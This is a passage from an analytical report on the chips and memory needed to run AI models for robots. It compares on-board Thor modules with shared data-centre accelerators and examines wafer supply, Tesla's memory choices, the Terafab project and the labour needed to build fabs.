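How much delay a robot can tolerate depends on the task. In the simulations in *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (Bansal, He and colleagues, 2026), robots stayed productive with network delays of 50 to 100 ms in each direction and got steadily slower beyond that. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by X Square Robot, a Chinese company with hundreds of robots at work. With an extra 200 ms of delay, robots that handle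 parcels finished 29.6% fewer of them. A company would need 42% more robots to make up the loss, and each extra robot needs its own motors, sensors and power chips.

### Batching

A chip reads a model's weights (its parameters) from memory and calculates with them at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. If an accelerator processes requests from n robots together, it does n times as many calculations but reads the weights only once. This technique is called batching. Adapted to n robots, the standard approximation that Jiang and colleagues use for the time is

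T = max(nF/C, M/B)

where F is the number of calculations for one robot, C the number the chip can do in a second, M the amount of data it has to read and B the amount it can read in a second. As long as reading takes longer than calculating, another robot adds no time. The number of robots that can share one reading in this way is roughly

(C/B) ÷ (F/M)

A VLA's backbone interprets the images and the instruction, and its action stage then generates the movements. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a B100, a data-centre accelerator, can do 219 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte. The action stage of π0 needs only 54 calculations per byte, so about four robots can share each reading of the weights before calculation becomes the bottleneck. The backbone needs 543 per byte because it applies the same weights to hundreds of pieces of image and text. Calculation is therefore the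 bottleneck even with one robot, and batching saves almost nothing.

An on-board chip serves only one robot, and most of its computing capacity goes unused even while the model is running. A Thor could do nearly 1,500 calculations in the time its memory takes to deliver one byte, so it runs at less than 4% of its peak speed in the action stage.

Bansal and colleagues measured how batching affects two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. The L40S and H100 are both Nvidia data-centre accelerators. The last column is calculated from the researchers' times.

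| Model and accelerator | Time for one robot | Time for five robots together | Gain in requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 on an L40S | 71.8 ms | 100.9 ms | 3.6 times |
| π0.5 on an L40S | 73.0 ms | 211.1 ms | 1.7 times |
| π0.5 on an H100 | 42.3 ms | 87.2 ms | 2.4 times |

Chiam and colleagues write that a VLA's output grows almost in proportion to the number of robots in the batch. These measurements show a smaller gain, especially for π0.5. *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (de Lasa, Mofayezi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difference between the two parts of the model. On an H100, a batch of four made the action stage take only 15–33% longer, but the backbone gained much less from batching.

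Batching also requires the robots to use the same weights, but a factory may have a differently trained model for each task. *MotionServe* (2026) describes a design in which all the robots share one backbone and each task adds only a small set of weights, so the accelerator can still batch requests for different tasks.

### Filling the idle time

Even without batching, robots can share an accelerator by taking turns, because a robot needs little or no new calculation while it performs a chunk of movements. De Lasa and colleagues found that an accelerator serving one robot was usually idle more than 80% of the time, and estimated that about 5 to 10 robots could take turns using it.

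An on-board chip has the same idle time, but no other robot can use it. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Thor limited to 70 W takes 156 ms to run π0, three times the theoretical figure from Jiang and colleagues. If the robot needs a new chunk twice a second, the chip is busy 31% of the time, and the chip is idle while the robot charges.

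With both techniques combined, one accelerator can serve many VLA robots. Adamopoulos and colleagues simulated requests to an RTX 6000 Pro, a high-end Nvidia graphics card, using the response time of a Thor as the deadline. Averaged over four VLAs, the card could serve 20 robots while meeting the deadline at least 98% of the time. Zhang and colleagues served 15 to 24 emulated robots on a consumer Blackwell card, depending on the model, with a typical response time below 150 ms. They could serve 14 when they used the timing of real parcel handling and required 95% of responses to meet their individual deadlines.

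If 20 robots shared an RTX 6000 Pro, each would use about 0.15% of a wafer, compared with 1% for a Thor. The card has one die of about 750 mm², and the yield model from the background section gives about 33 working dies of that size per wafer. The card's 96 GB of memory would provide 4.8 GB per robot, 96% less DRAM than a T5000. The smallest Thor module, which has 16 GB, is a fairer comparison because these VLAs need only about 10 GB. Compared with that module, sharing would cut the DRAM per robot by about 70%.

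Adamopoulos and colleagues estimate that sharing makes the computing hardware 6.8 times cheaper, based on prices of $5,500 for a Thor and about $16,000 for the card. Their estimate leaves out the rest of the server, the wireless network and any processor that stays on the robot, so the real saving is smaller.

### The DreamZero test

DreamZero is a world action model, which generates a short video of the predicted future and derives the robot's movements from it. It needs far more computing than a VLA but may make robots more adaptable. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), Nvidia's developers tested both kinds of model in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects. DreamZero completed 62% of the work on average, compared with 27% for the best VLA.

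Batching doesn't help DreamZero. Each chunk of video consists of thousands of tokens (small pieces of data), which the model processes in parallel, so one robot's request is enough to keep a B300 calculating at full speed. A batch of two would take twice as long, so the accelerator has to serve the robots one after another.

For their September 2026 article, Chiam and colleagues ran DreamZero on a B300 with most of the optimisations Nvidia had published, including four-bit numbers. They assumed a network round trip of 10 ms, which means the accelerator is on the same site as the robots. Each response contained 1.6 seconds of movement, so the network, the queue and the calculation together could take up to 1.6 seconds before a robot ran out of instructions and stopped. The B300 could serve at most seven robots. With seven, 99% of responses arrived within 1.16 seconds, and no robot ran out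 of instructions. A server with eight B300s could therefore serve 56 robots.

Chiam and colleagues also calculated how many robots must share a B300 before it uses less silicon per robot than putting a Thor in each one. The break-even point is about seven robots for leading-edge wafers and five for DRAM. On this workload, sharing a B300 uses about as much leading-edge wafer area per robot as onboard Thors, and somewhat less DRAM.

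The earlier wafer figures give the same result for logic. A B300 has two dies of about 800 mm², and a wafer yields 29 such dies without flaws, so one accelerator takes

2 ÷ 29 ≈ 6.9%

of a wafer, or as much as 6.9 Thors. For memory, a B300 has 288 GB of HBM. At three times the wafer area per bit, that is equivalent to 864 GB of ordinary DRAM, or 6.8 Thors with 128 GB each, somewhat more than the five that Chiam and colleagues give. The table shows how the break-even points change with other assumptions.

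| Assumption | Robots per B300 at break-even |
|---|---|
| Logic wafers, flawless dies only | 6.9 |
| Logic wafers, if makers could salvage every flawed die | 4.4 |
| Logic wafers, if Thor's die measures 780 mm² instead of 400 mm² | 2 |
| DRAM, 128 GB on board | 6.8 |
| DRAM, 96 GB on board (Tesla's AI5) | 9 |
| DRAM, 32 GB on board | 27 |

The wafer break-even could well be lower than seven robots per B300, which would favour sharing. But a robot maker that can manage with 32 GB on board would save more DRAM that way than by sharing a B300 among seven robots.

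All these figures compare a B300 with a chip that cannot run DreamZero in real time. Nvidia's developers needed two GB200s to run the model seven times a second, and Chiam and colleagues put the computing power of that pair at about twenty times a Thor's. A Thor would therefore manage

7 ÷ 20 = 0.35

runs a second, or one every 2.9 seconds, and each run produces only 1.6 seconds of movement. On paper, two Thors working together could just about keep up. The robot would then take 2% of a wafer, twice its share of a B300, and the two modules could draw up to 260 W.

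The test also does not show how well the robots would have worked, because Chiam and colleagues did not check the quality of the movements. DreamZero normally refines its video and movements in several denoising steps, which gradually turn random noise into a usable result. The test used a single step to save time, but without the retraining that Nvidia recommends for this setting. In Nvidia's table-clearing test, the model completed 83% of the work with four steps. With one step, this fell to 52% without retraining and 74% with it. Four steps took 350 ms and one step took 150 ms. If the ratio is the same on a B300, using four steps would reduce the number of robots per accelerator from seven to three.

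The 1.6-second limit is also generous, because it keeps a robot from stopping but lets it act on an image more than a second old. Nvidia's developers aimed for a response within about 200 ms, and to meet that target a B300 could hardly serve more than one robot. An extra 200 ms of delay cut parcel robots' output by almost a third, so a fleet with seven robots per B300 might get much less done even if none of them ever stopped.

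### Accelerators for 100 million robots

At seven robots per accelerator, 100 million robots working at the same time would need

100,000,000 ÷ 7 ≈ 14.3 million accelerators

Wafer use gives a rough idea of how many accelerators companies make now. If TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines produce 3.6 million wafers a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, and the 12% that Epoch AI attributes to the largest AI chip designers in 2025 had all gone into chips like the B300, the year's output would have been

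3,600,000 × 12% × 29 ÷ 2 ≈ 6.3 million

The robots would need more than two years of that output. Many AI chips are smaller than a B300, so the actual number was probably different, and output has grown since. But 14.3 million accelerators would add substantially to demand that the industry already cannot meet.

The number of accelerators needed each year depends on how quickly companies build the fleet. If the number of working robots grew by 10 million a year, the fleet would need 1.4 million accelerators a year, 23% of estimated output in 2025. If it grew by 100 million a year, the fleet would need 14.3 million.

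The robots would need about a million logic wafers whether they share B300s or carry Thors, but other requirements differ. The B300s would need 4.1 exabytes of HBM, more than the 3 exabytes of high-speed memory in the Commercial Times projection for all cloud computing in 2026. Unlike the Thors, they would also need CoWoS packaging. The B300s would draw 17 to 20 gigawatts before cooling, whereas 100 million Thors would draw 4 to 13 gigawatts from the robots' batteries.

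If the robots used VLAs instead, the numbers would be much smaller. At 20 robots per card, 100 million robots would need 5 million cards like the RTX 6000 Pro. Making these cards would take about 150,000 logic wafers and no HBM or CoWoS. So the number of wafers needed depends more on the kind of model robots use than on where it runs, at least if world action models can't be made to run on much less compute.

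The case for sharing is stronger when some robots are charging or under repair. If a third of all robots are out of use at any time, a company needs 150 million robots to have 100 million at work. With on-board computing it has to buy 150 million Thors, which take 1.5 million wafers. With sharing it still needs only 14.3 million accelerators, which take about a third fewer wafers. If every robot were always at work, the two options would take about the same number.

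A company can pool accelerators this way only among robots close to them. Adamopoulos and colleagues compared a server on the factory's own wireless network with one in the cloud, each with 24 robots for every model. The share of responses that arrived on time was 18–24% lower with the cloud server, depending on the accelerator. A factory in Germany therefore couldn't simply use accelerators that are idle at night in Texas. Each site needs enough accelerators for its own busiest hour.

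### Why robots still need their own chips

The strongest reason for running the model on board is that connections fail. A robot may lose its signal behind a steel shelf, or when it moves from one wireless access point to another. A robot arm on a factory bench can stop safely when this happens, but a humanoid halfway through a step has to keep its balance. Many places, such as basements and remote building sites, have no good connection.

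*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) compares the same navigation model on a remote server and on an on-board Thor computer. Average response times were similar, at 196 ms for the server, including the network, and 204 ms for the Thor. But the server's times varied more and occasionally jumped, so the report recommends the on-board version for tasks such as following a moving person or object. *Habilis-β* (2026) makes a similar case for on-board computing and adds that the robot then doesn't depend on a remote service.

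Figure's robots are the best-known example of this approach, but there are others. Nvidia reports that Franka Robotics has run GR00T N1.6 entirely on board a two-armed robot. Nvidia has a commercial interest in such examples because it makes the Jetson modules, though it also sells the data-centre accelerators that would replace them.

On-board computing shortens the time a robot can run on a charge. Adamopoulos and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 45%. The reduction is probably smaller for a humanoid. If it draws 300 W without the computer (an illustrative figure), adding a Thor at its full 130 W shortens the time on a 2 kWh battery from 6.7 hours to 4.7, or by 30%. Sending images over the network also uses power. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the board that processes and transmits them draws 20 to 30 W.

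Better on-board models could reduce the need for accelerators. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) found that the time a VLA takes on a Thor depends mainly on how many rounds of calculation it needs to generate its movements. The number of parameters explained at most 15% of the variation in that time, so developers may be able to speed up a model without making it much smaller. Nvidia has also announced Cosmos 3 Edge, a world model with 4 billion parameters meant to run on Thor. Shrinking this kind of model may make it much less capable, though. A version of DreamZero with 5 billion parameters completed 21% of the work on simple tasks, compared with 50% for the 14-billion version trained in the same way.

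If robot models keep growing, fewer will be able to run on board. Jiang and colleagues calculate that an on-board Thor chip could run a VLA with 17 billion parameters only about twice a second, while a B100 in a data centre could run one with 81 billion almost ten times a second.

Even with its main model in a data centre, a robot needs a chip for balance, motor control and safe stopping. It has to notice when the connection fails or an instruction arrives too late, and then switch to simple movements of its own. This local chip reduces the silicon that sharing saves. If it takes a share f of the wafer area of a Thor, the break-even point rises from seven robots per accelerator to

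7 ÷ (1 − f)

A 100 mm² leading-edge chip would use about 17% as much wafer area as a Thor, which raises the break-even point to 8.4 robots. DreamZero's limit of seven robots would then be below break-even, but a VLA fleet's 20 robots would still be well above the break-even point for their smaller card.

But the local chip may not need a leading-edge node. Nvidia's SONIC project runs a humanoid's motion controller 50 times a second on a Jetson Orin, whose main chip Samsung makes on an older process. Robots with this kind of controller would use no TSMC wafers for their on-board processors, and would compete with data centres only for memory and for the data-centre accelerators that the robots share.

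## Who gets the chips when output is short

When a chipmaker can't fill every order, it first fills those from customers with binding contracts. It tends to use the rest of its capacity for the products that earn it the most, and the remaining buyers pay higher prices or wait. Robot makers are at a disadvantage because they order small quantities and most of their robots don't yet earn money. This could change quickly if robots become useful, since working robots might earn more per wafer than data centres do.

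### Contracts and deposits

In June 2026 the memory maker Micron announced 16 supply agreements that run until the end of 2030, and it published unusually detailed terms. Under these take-or-pay contracts, customers must pay for the agreed quantity even if they no longer want it. Lichtenberg's *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (2026) reports that customers backed their promises with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are bank guarantees. The contracts' stated value of $100 billion is only the minimum Micron can enforce, S&P Global (2026) explains. About three months later, the deposits and guarantees had grown to $32 billion and the contracted revenue to about $150 billion, according to The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*.

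Each agreement sets a highest and a lowest price. The highest is close to the market price in the second quarter of 2026. With the third quarter's 40% rise in contract prices and the 10–20% forecast for the fourth, a customer without such a cap would pay about

1.4 × 1.1 ≈ 1.5 to 1.4 × 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as much as a customer with one. In return, Micron gets a lowest price that would still give it a higher profit margin than its best quarter in any earlier boom.

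The customers are four very large companies, three medium-sized ones and nine smaller car suppliers. Some of them may also make robots, but Micron did not list robot makers as a group. A robot maker with enough cash could probably still sign a contract, because in June the agreements covered only about 20% of Micron's DRAM and 33% of its flash, according to 杨 in *手握千亿美元保底长单！美光CEO：内存已成AI时代战略资产*. Waiting could be risky, because Micron expects memory to be much scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. TechRadar's *Fed up of AI eating all the RAM?* reports this forecast but points out that Micron benefits when investors believe it.

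Small buyers can lose their supplier altogether. Micron decided to close its consumer business at the end of February 2026. Jalopnik's *AI Data Center Demand May Cause A New Chip Shortage* quotes a Micron executive as saying the aim was to improve supply for the company's "larger, strategic customers in faster-growing segments".

### What suppliers earn

Nvidia has to divide its TSMC wafers between accelerators and Jetson modules. Chiam and colleagues estimate Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at 75% or more for data-centre chips and about 65% for Jetson. They conclude that Jetson will compete for wafers "from the back of the queue".

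A company that is short of wafers cares most about its profit on each one. At the launch price of $2,999 and a margin of 65%, a T5000 module earns Nvidia about $1,950. With 100 processors to a wafer, that is

$1,950 × 100 = $195,000

If a B300 sells for $40,000 (an illustrative figure) at a margin of 75%, it earns $30,000, and a wafer yields 14.5 of them without salvaging flawed dies:

$30,000 × 14.5 = $435,000

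Accelerators would then earn Nvidia more than twice as much per wafer. The gap in profit per DRAM wafer is about the same.

A robot maker could close this gap by paying more. Nvidia would need a profit of $4,350 on each module, and at launch the module cost about $1,050 to make, so the price would have to be about $5,400. Memory has since become more expensive, and if Nvidia now pays $12 a gigabyte instead of $3.50, the price would have to be about $6,500. That is $3,500 above the launch price, or 10% of the parts cost of a $35,500 humanoid. The maker of an expensive robot could afford this, but the maker of a $9,000 one might not be able to.

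Tesla designs its own processors and buys wafers from the foundries, so Nvidia's margins don't affect it directly. Tyson's *Elon Musk prioritizing humanoid robot advances, says TSMC CEO* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told a conference in Taiwan how he had answered Musk's worries about getting enough processors for robots: "If you are willing to pay us, then please don't worry too much." A foundry has little reason to prefer one customer's dies to another's if both pay the same for a wafer. But Wei made the remark before the shortage of 2026, and TSMC doesn't make the DRAM that robots also need.

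Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung and TSMC will both make Tesla's AI5 chip. Even so, Musk said in March 2026 that Samsung, TSMC and Micron together could not meet all of Tesla's needs (Carlson and Grush, 2026, *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*).

### Tesla's memory cut

In April 2026 Musk said that AI5 would go into Optimus robots and data centres, because the older AI4 was good enough for cars (Electrek, 2026). The table gives the dates of his later changes to the memory of AI5 and its successor, AI6.

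| Chip | Original plan | 1 October 2026 | By 4 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI5 | 144 GB | 72 GB | 96 GB |
| AI6 | 216 GB | 144 GB | 144 GB |

Musk called the memory cut "the only way to get enough volume for Optimus production" and said it greatly reduced costs, according to Asianet Newsable. Tesla later raised the AI5's memory from 72GB to 96GB to avoid being the only buyer of the smallest version, ITHome's *马斯克改口：特斯拉 AI5 芯片内存由 72GB 上调至 96GB* reports. A company that uses the same type of memory as other buyers has a better chance of finding extra stock when its own supplier runs short.

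"Enough volume" probably means enough memory at a price and on a date that Tesla was willing to accept. A million robots with 144 GB each would need only 0.3% of the DRAM that all the world's lines could make, so total output can't explain why the cut was necessary. Tesla also had enough money. The robots' memory would cost about $1.7 billion at $12 a gigabyte, or about $4.4 billion if the price has since followed TrendForce's index to roughly $30. In the same week as the announcement, Tesla arranged $30 billion in credit and said it had no plans to use any of it in 2026, so it could presumably have offered a deposit like those of Micron's customers. Going from 144 to 96 GB saves about $580 per robot at the lower price and $1,450 at the higher one.

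For some models, simple arithmetic supports Musk's argument that Optimus will hardly suffer because memory speed matters more than size. If a robot has to read its whole model ten times a second at the T5000's 273 GB a second, the model can't be larger than

273 ÷ 10 ≈ 27 GB

If AI5's memory were three times as fast (an illustrative assumption), the limit would be 82 GB, which still fits in 96 GB. But a robot could use more memory for a second model, a longer record of what it has seen, or a model that reads only part of its weights at each step.

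A fair test would run the same Optimus software on AI5 boards with 72, 96 and 144 GB, all with the same memory speed, and compare how quickly and how often the robots complete tasks. These should include long tasks in which the robot must remember where it left things. Current models are small enough that the three boards might well perform equally, so the test should be repeated with larger models. Outsiders can't try this until Tesla puts AI5 into its robots, which it plans to do in 2027.

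CNA's *Tesla scraps AI4.5 chip over memory bandwidth issues, The Information reports* offers some indirect evidence that memory speed limits Tesla's chips. It reports that Tesla abandoned an intermediate car processor in late 2026. This is consistent with half of Musk's argument, but it doesn't show that a robot can do without the extra capacity.

The same article reports that Tesla is now reviewing whether AI5 and AI6 could go into cars. In November, Musk was still reserving AI5 for Optimus. If Tesla does put these chips in cars, the cars could use far more of them than its robots. One analyst expected Tesla to deliver 497,000 cars in the third quarter, or about two million a year at that pace. Tesla's driving computers have traditionally contained two identical chips, according to UA.News' *Musk says Tesla will not install AI5 chip in cars*, so the cars would need about four million AI5s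 a year. A million robots with one chip each would need a quarter of that.

### What each buyer could pay per wafer

Contracts expire and suppliers can change their prices, so in the long run much depends on how much each buyer can afford. One way to compare them is to calculate what all the chips from one wafer earn in a year. If a robot does work worth $50,000 a year and its processor takes 1/100 of a wafer, the robots supplied by that wafer earn

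$50,000 × 100 = $5 million

If the wafer instead yields 25 accelerators, which their owner rents out at $4 an hour throughout the year, they earn

25 × $4 × 8,760 ≈ $0.9 million

The 1/100 comes from Chiam and colleagues' estimate that making a million robot processors takes ten thousand wafers. The other inputs are illustrative. Work worth $50,000 is roughly two full-time shifts at $12 an hour. Twenty-five accelerators per wafer is generous for a chip with two 800 mm² dies, since a wafer yields 14.5 if every die has to be flawless and about 32 if the maker can salvage every die. The assumption that customers rent an accelerator every hour of the year is also generous.

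Both buyers must cover other costs before they can bid for chips. The table spreads equipment costs over five years. The robot's body costs $39,000, which is Goldman Sachs's average humanoid price for 2025 minus the price of a Thor module. The other costs are illustrative.

| Per year | One robot | One accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| Robot body, or rest of the server and its building | $8,000 | $7,000 |
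| Electricity and repairs | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Installation, supervision and staff | $12,000 | $1,000 |
| Left over to pay for chips | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Number per logic wafer | 100 | 25 |
| Left over per logic wafer | $2.5 million | $0.63 million |
| Number per DRAM wafer | 15.6 | 2.3 |
| Left over per DRAM wafer | $390,000 | $58,000 |

On these assumptions, a robot and an accelerator happen to leave the same amount, but the robot uses much less silicon. A robot's owner could therefore bid four times as much as an accelerator's owner for a logic wafer and almost seven times as much for a DRAM wafer. The DRAM figures are for 128 GB in each robot and 288 GB of HBM in each accelerator. With 96 GB in each robot, a DRAM wafer would supply about 21 robots and leave $520,000.

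Chiam and colleagues put the break-even points at seven Thors per B300 for logic and five for DRAM. Using these ratios instead, if a robot and an accelerator each leave $25,000 to spend on chips, the robot's owner could bid seven times as much per unit of logic as the accelerator's owner, and five times as much per unit of DRAM.

No buyer can bid both amounts in the table at once, because the same $25,000 has to pay for logic, memory, packaging and the supplier's profit. But if TSMC charges $20,000 for a leading-edge wafer (an illustrative figure), the accelerators from that wafer leave about 30 times that amount in their first year. Even though buyers also have to cover the other costs, TSMC could raise its price considerably and still have more orders than it could fill. This helps explain why contracts and customer relationships matter so much.

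The robot's work must be worth about $31,000 a year to match the accelerator's bid for logic. Of this, $25,000 covers its other costs and $6,250 goes towards chips. For DRAM the threshold is about $29,000. Below $25,000, the robot would lose money even if its chips were free.

### Why robots may bid less than this

Few humanoids earn anything like $31,000 today. Tesla plans to keep its early Optimus robots for training and, Teslarati reports, to start deliveries to outside companies only at the end of 2027. Until then, Tesla has to pay for the chips from its other income or investors' money. Even a robot with a paid job may be slow. If it works one shift a day at half a person's speed, at the same $12 an hour, its work is worth about $12,500 a year. Robot makers can therefore justify high bids for chips only by what they expect future robots to earn.

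Successful robots would also lower the price of the work they do. If the price of a task falls 38%, from $50,000 a year to $31,000, robot makers lose their advantage in bidding for logic chips. A few hundred thousand robots probably wouldn't lower prices that much across the economy, but they could in a narrow field such as moving boxes in warehouses. Two other changes would strengthen robot makers' bids. Goldman Sachs expects the average price of a humanoid to halve by 2035, which would cut the annual cost in the table by about $4,000, and the rental price of accelerators may fall if companies build many more of them.

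An AI company may value accelerators at more than their rental price, particularly if it uses them for research. The bid for robot logic is higher only while an hour on an accelerator is worth less than about $12.60 at 25 accelerators per wafer, or about $21 at 14.5 per wafer. Companies that value an hour at $20 may not bid the rental price up to that level, because research often pays off years later and some of the benefit goes to competitors, so even a company that is right about the value may not be able to borrow enough. The $4 in the calculation could therefore be far below what AI research is worth to society. The $50,000 for a robot may also be far below its worth to society if the robot helps to build something as valuable as a fab.

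Musk's companies buy chips for both AI and robots, and AI has received far more of them so far. In October 2026 he said he was highly confident that they would add 10 gigawatts of AI computing in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026). If Rubin accelerators supplied all of it, Patel's figures imply 550,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, which could instead make processors for 55 million robots. Tesla couldn't build that many robots in 2027 even if it had every chip it needed, so a company with money to spend now can put it into accelerators far more quickly than into robots. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that Musk values AI more highly per wafer.

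### The car-chip shortage of 2021

Small customers can run short of chips when output is scarce, as carmakers did in 2021. When car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, carmakers cancelled many chip orders, and chipmakers gave the capacity to companies that made laptops, phones and game consoles. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the fabs were full. Throughout 2021, carmakers had to stop assembly lines because they lacked chips that often cost only a few dollars.

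Carmakers would gladly have paid ten times the usual price for a $3 chip needed to finish a $30,000 car, but an order placed at a full fab still takes months to produce. A robot maker could face the same problem with a microcontroller or a gate driver, and Wei's advice to pay would not help much in the first few months.

The comparison with the car chip shortage is weak in other ways. The missing car chips came mostly from mature nodes, whereas robots compete with data centres mainly for DRAM and leading-edge logic. Robot makers are also new customers, whereas carmakers had given up an existing place in the queue. Makers of cheap mature chips had little reason to build fabs for a boom that might soon end. By contrast, Micron's gross margin was almost 85% in the spring of 2026, and the company plans to spend $45 billion on expansion in its 2027 financial year, according to Lichtenberg.

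Carmakers' response to the 2026 memory shortage may be more relevant to robots. In February an analyst at Counterpoint saw signs of panic buying in the car industry. Jalopnik reports that Ford's finance chief said the company had enough supply but was paying more for it. By June nine smaller car suppliers had signed five-year agreements with Micron. Robot makers could do the same if they are confident enough about their future production to promise payment until 2030. A start-up that doesn't know whether it will sell a thousand robots or a hundred thousand would take a large risk by signing.

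### Terafab

A company can also avoid competing for chips by making its own, as Tesla and SpaceX plan to do at Terafab. In a statement quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Musk's Tesla, SpaceX Confirm $16.8 Billion 'Terafab' Chip Plant*, SpaceX cited a "looming gulf between supply and demand" as the reason for the project. Musk said on Tesla's October results call that Terafab was important, and perhaps necessary, for building Optimus in large numbers, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026).

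The project has two sites, which are easy to confuse because Musk first announced Terafab as an Austin project in March:

- The Austin site is a research fab at Tesla's existing factory. SpaceX broke ground there in April 2026, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). Musk hopes to produce a first test chip in May or June 2027. It will contain a simple kind of memory circuit that chipmakers commonly use to refine a new process.
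- The Grimes County site, near the town of Anderson and northwest of Houston, is the main plant. Construction of its first phase began in October 2026, according to data from the Dodge Construction Network cited in Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Robot processors in large numbers would have to come from here.

The companies have announced $16.8 billion for the first phase in Grimes County. The frequently quoted size of 100 million square feet (9.3 km²) is planned for the finished complex. According to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, planning documents describe up to four phases and a total cost of $55–119 billion. Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* reports that Texas has promised a $30 million grant. The project also gets large tax reductions.

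The source of the rest of the money is less clear. Musk said in October that the equipment would cost at least tens of billions of dollars by early 2028 and probably more than $100 billion in the long term. Tesla and SpaceX had not yet agreed on how to split the cost. Tesla's new credit includes a loan that lets it draw up to $20 billion, but that limit falls to $10 billion in September 2027 and $5 billion three months later, before many of Terafab's machines are likely to arrive.

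The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* notes that a leading-edge logic fab in the United States can take three years or more to build. Musk put "big error bars" on his target of volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. Neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run a leading-edge fab before, though Intel is contributing its newest manufacturing process, 14A. That process is for logic chips, so it doesn't solve the problem of making DRAM, the component that led Tesla to redesign AI5. According to Origo, Musk ruled out handing control of Terafab to TSMC but left open whether TSMC might rent part of it.

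Terafab will also have to compete for lithography machines. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly. Tom's Hardware mentions unofficial reports that the first one should arrive in mid-2027. The plan reported by Nikkei, for 300,000 logic wafers and 700,000 memory wafers a month, would need a great many. Patel's figures imply about 20 EUV passes for a logic wafer, five for a DRAM wafer and 590,000 passes a year for each machine:

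(300,000 × 12 × 20 + 700,000 × 12 × 5) ÷ 590,000 ≈ 190 machines

ASML hopes to make about 110 standard EUV machines in 2028. Even if each machine worked three times as fast as Patel assumes, Terafab would need more than 60. Until ASML expands further, most of the machines Terafab gets will be ones that TSMC, Samsung or a memory maker would otherwise have bought. Terafab could therefore give Musk's companies a larger share of the world's chips while adding less to total output than its size suggests.

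Terafab's published goals don't fit together well. Its owners want it to produce chips for one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing a year. At Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic per gigawatt, the planned 3.6 million logic wafers a year would be enough for about 65 gigawatts, and the memory wafers for about 50. Chips that draw more power for their size could narrow this gap, but closing it would require them to draw about 15 times as much. The $119 billion budget also looks small, since it is less than three times what Micron plans to invest in 2027, and Terafab's memory lines alone would be more than a third as large as all the DRAM lines in the world.

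If the plant succeeds, Musk's companies will still have to divide its output among cars, robots and the data centres that SpaceX plans to put in space. In March, Musk expected xAI, the AI company that SpaceX owns, to use the vast majority of the chips, according to Carlson and Grush. A small share could still be enough for Optimus. At the full planned scale, 5% of the logic wafers would yield processors for 18 million robots a year, and 5% of the memory wafers would supply almost nine million robots with 96 GB each. But Tesla will have to buy these chips from Samsung, TSMC and the memory makers until at least late 2028.

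## Chips needed by the robots that build and run fabs

Musk's plans for Optimus involve two fleets. The larger one, which accounts for nearly all the robots in his forecasts, would do general work in homes, warehouses and factories. The smaller one would build and run fabs and make their equipment and materials. *What Is Elon Musk's Terafab Project?* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Musk wants 100 to 200 gigawatts of chips for Optimus. If each robot draws as much power as a Jetson Thor, that would be enough for roughly a billion robots, while a million robots building and running fabs would need only 0.13 gigawatts. Only the smaller fleet is part of the fab-building loop, so only its chips count as an input to building fabs.

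### How many people build and run a fab

The best public figures on the labor needed to build a fab come from TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona. While TSMC was fitting out its first fab there, 12,000 people worked on the site every day, according to Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction*. That is probably too high for one fab, because a second was already under construction nearby. The first fab's planned capacity was 20,000 wafers a month (Taipei Times, 2023). The site's newest part, where TSMC plans several more fabs, now has 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers, according to Cirrone's *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (2026).

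Some official figures are much higher because they count everyone who ever works on the site. CHIPS for America expects more than 20,000 construction jobs over five years for the first three fabs, according to its *TSMC Arizona Community Impact Report* (2024). The federal government expects the expansion to employ another 40,000 construction and trade workers over the next four years, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC's Arizona Expansion*. An electrician who stays three months counts as much in these totals as a supervisor who stays four years, so the totals don't show how many robots a site would need at once.

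Running a fab takes fewer people than building one, because automatic carriers already move wafers between machines. Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) reports that the first Arizona fab employed 3,000 people, mostly engineers and technicians, and that TSMC expected to need 6,000 for three fabs. Suppliers' employees also work at the site. Wccftech's *TSMC Continues To Fight Criticism For Bringing Foreign Workers* cites an older estimate of 10,000 workers at full operation, including 4,500 TSMC employees. TSMC was planning two fabs at the time, so the estimate was about 5,000 workers per fab.

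Fabs in Asia seem to need fewer employees for the same output. In 2024 TSMC planned to employ about 3,400 people at two fabs in Kumamoto, Japan, with a combined capacity of more than 100,000 wafers a month. The whole company has 83,825 employees, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026) equates a million wafers a month with 70% of TSMC's output, which implies a total of about 1.4 million.

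| Site or company | Employees | Wafers a month | Employees per 20,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Arizona fab | 3,000 | 20,000 | 3,000 |
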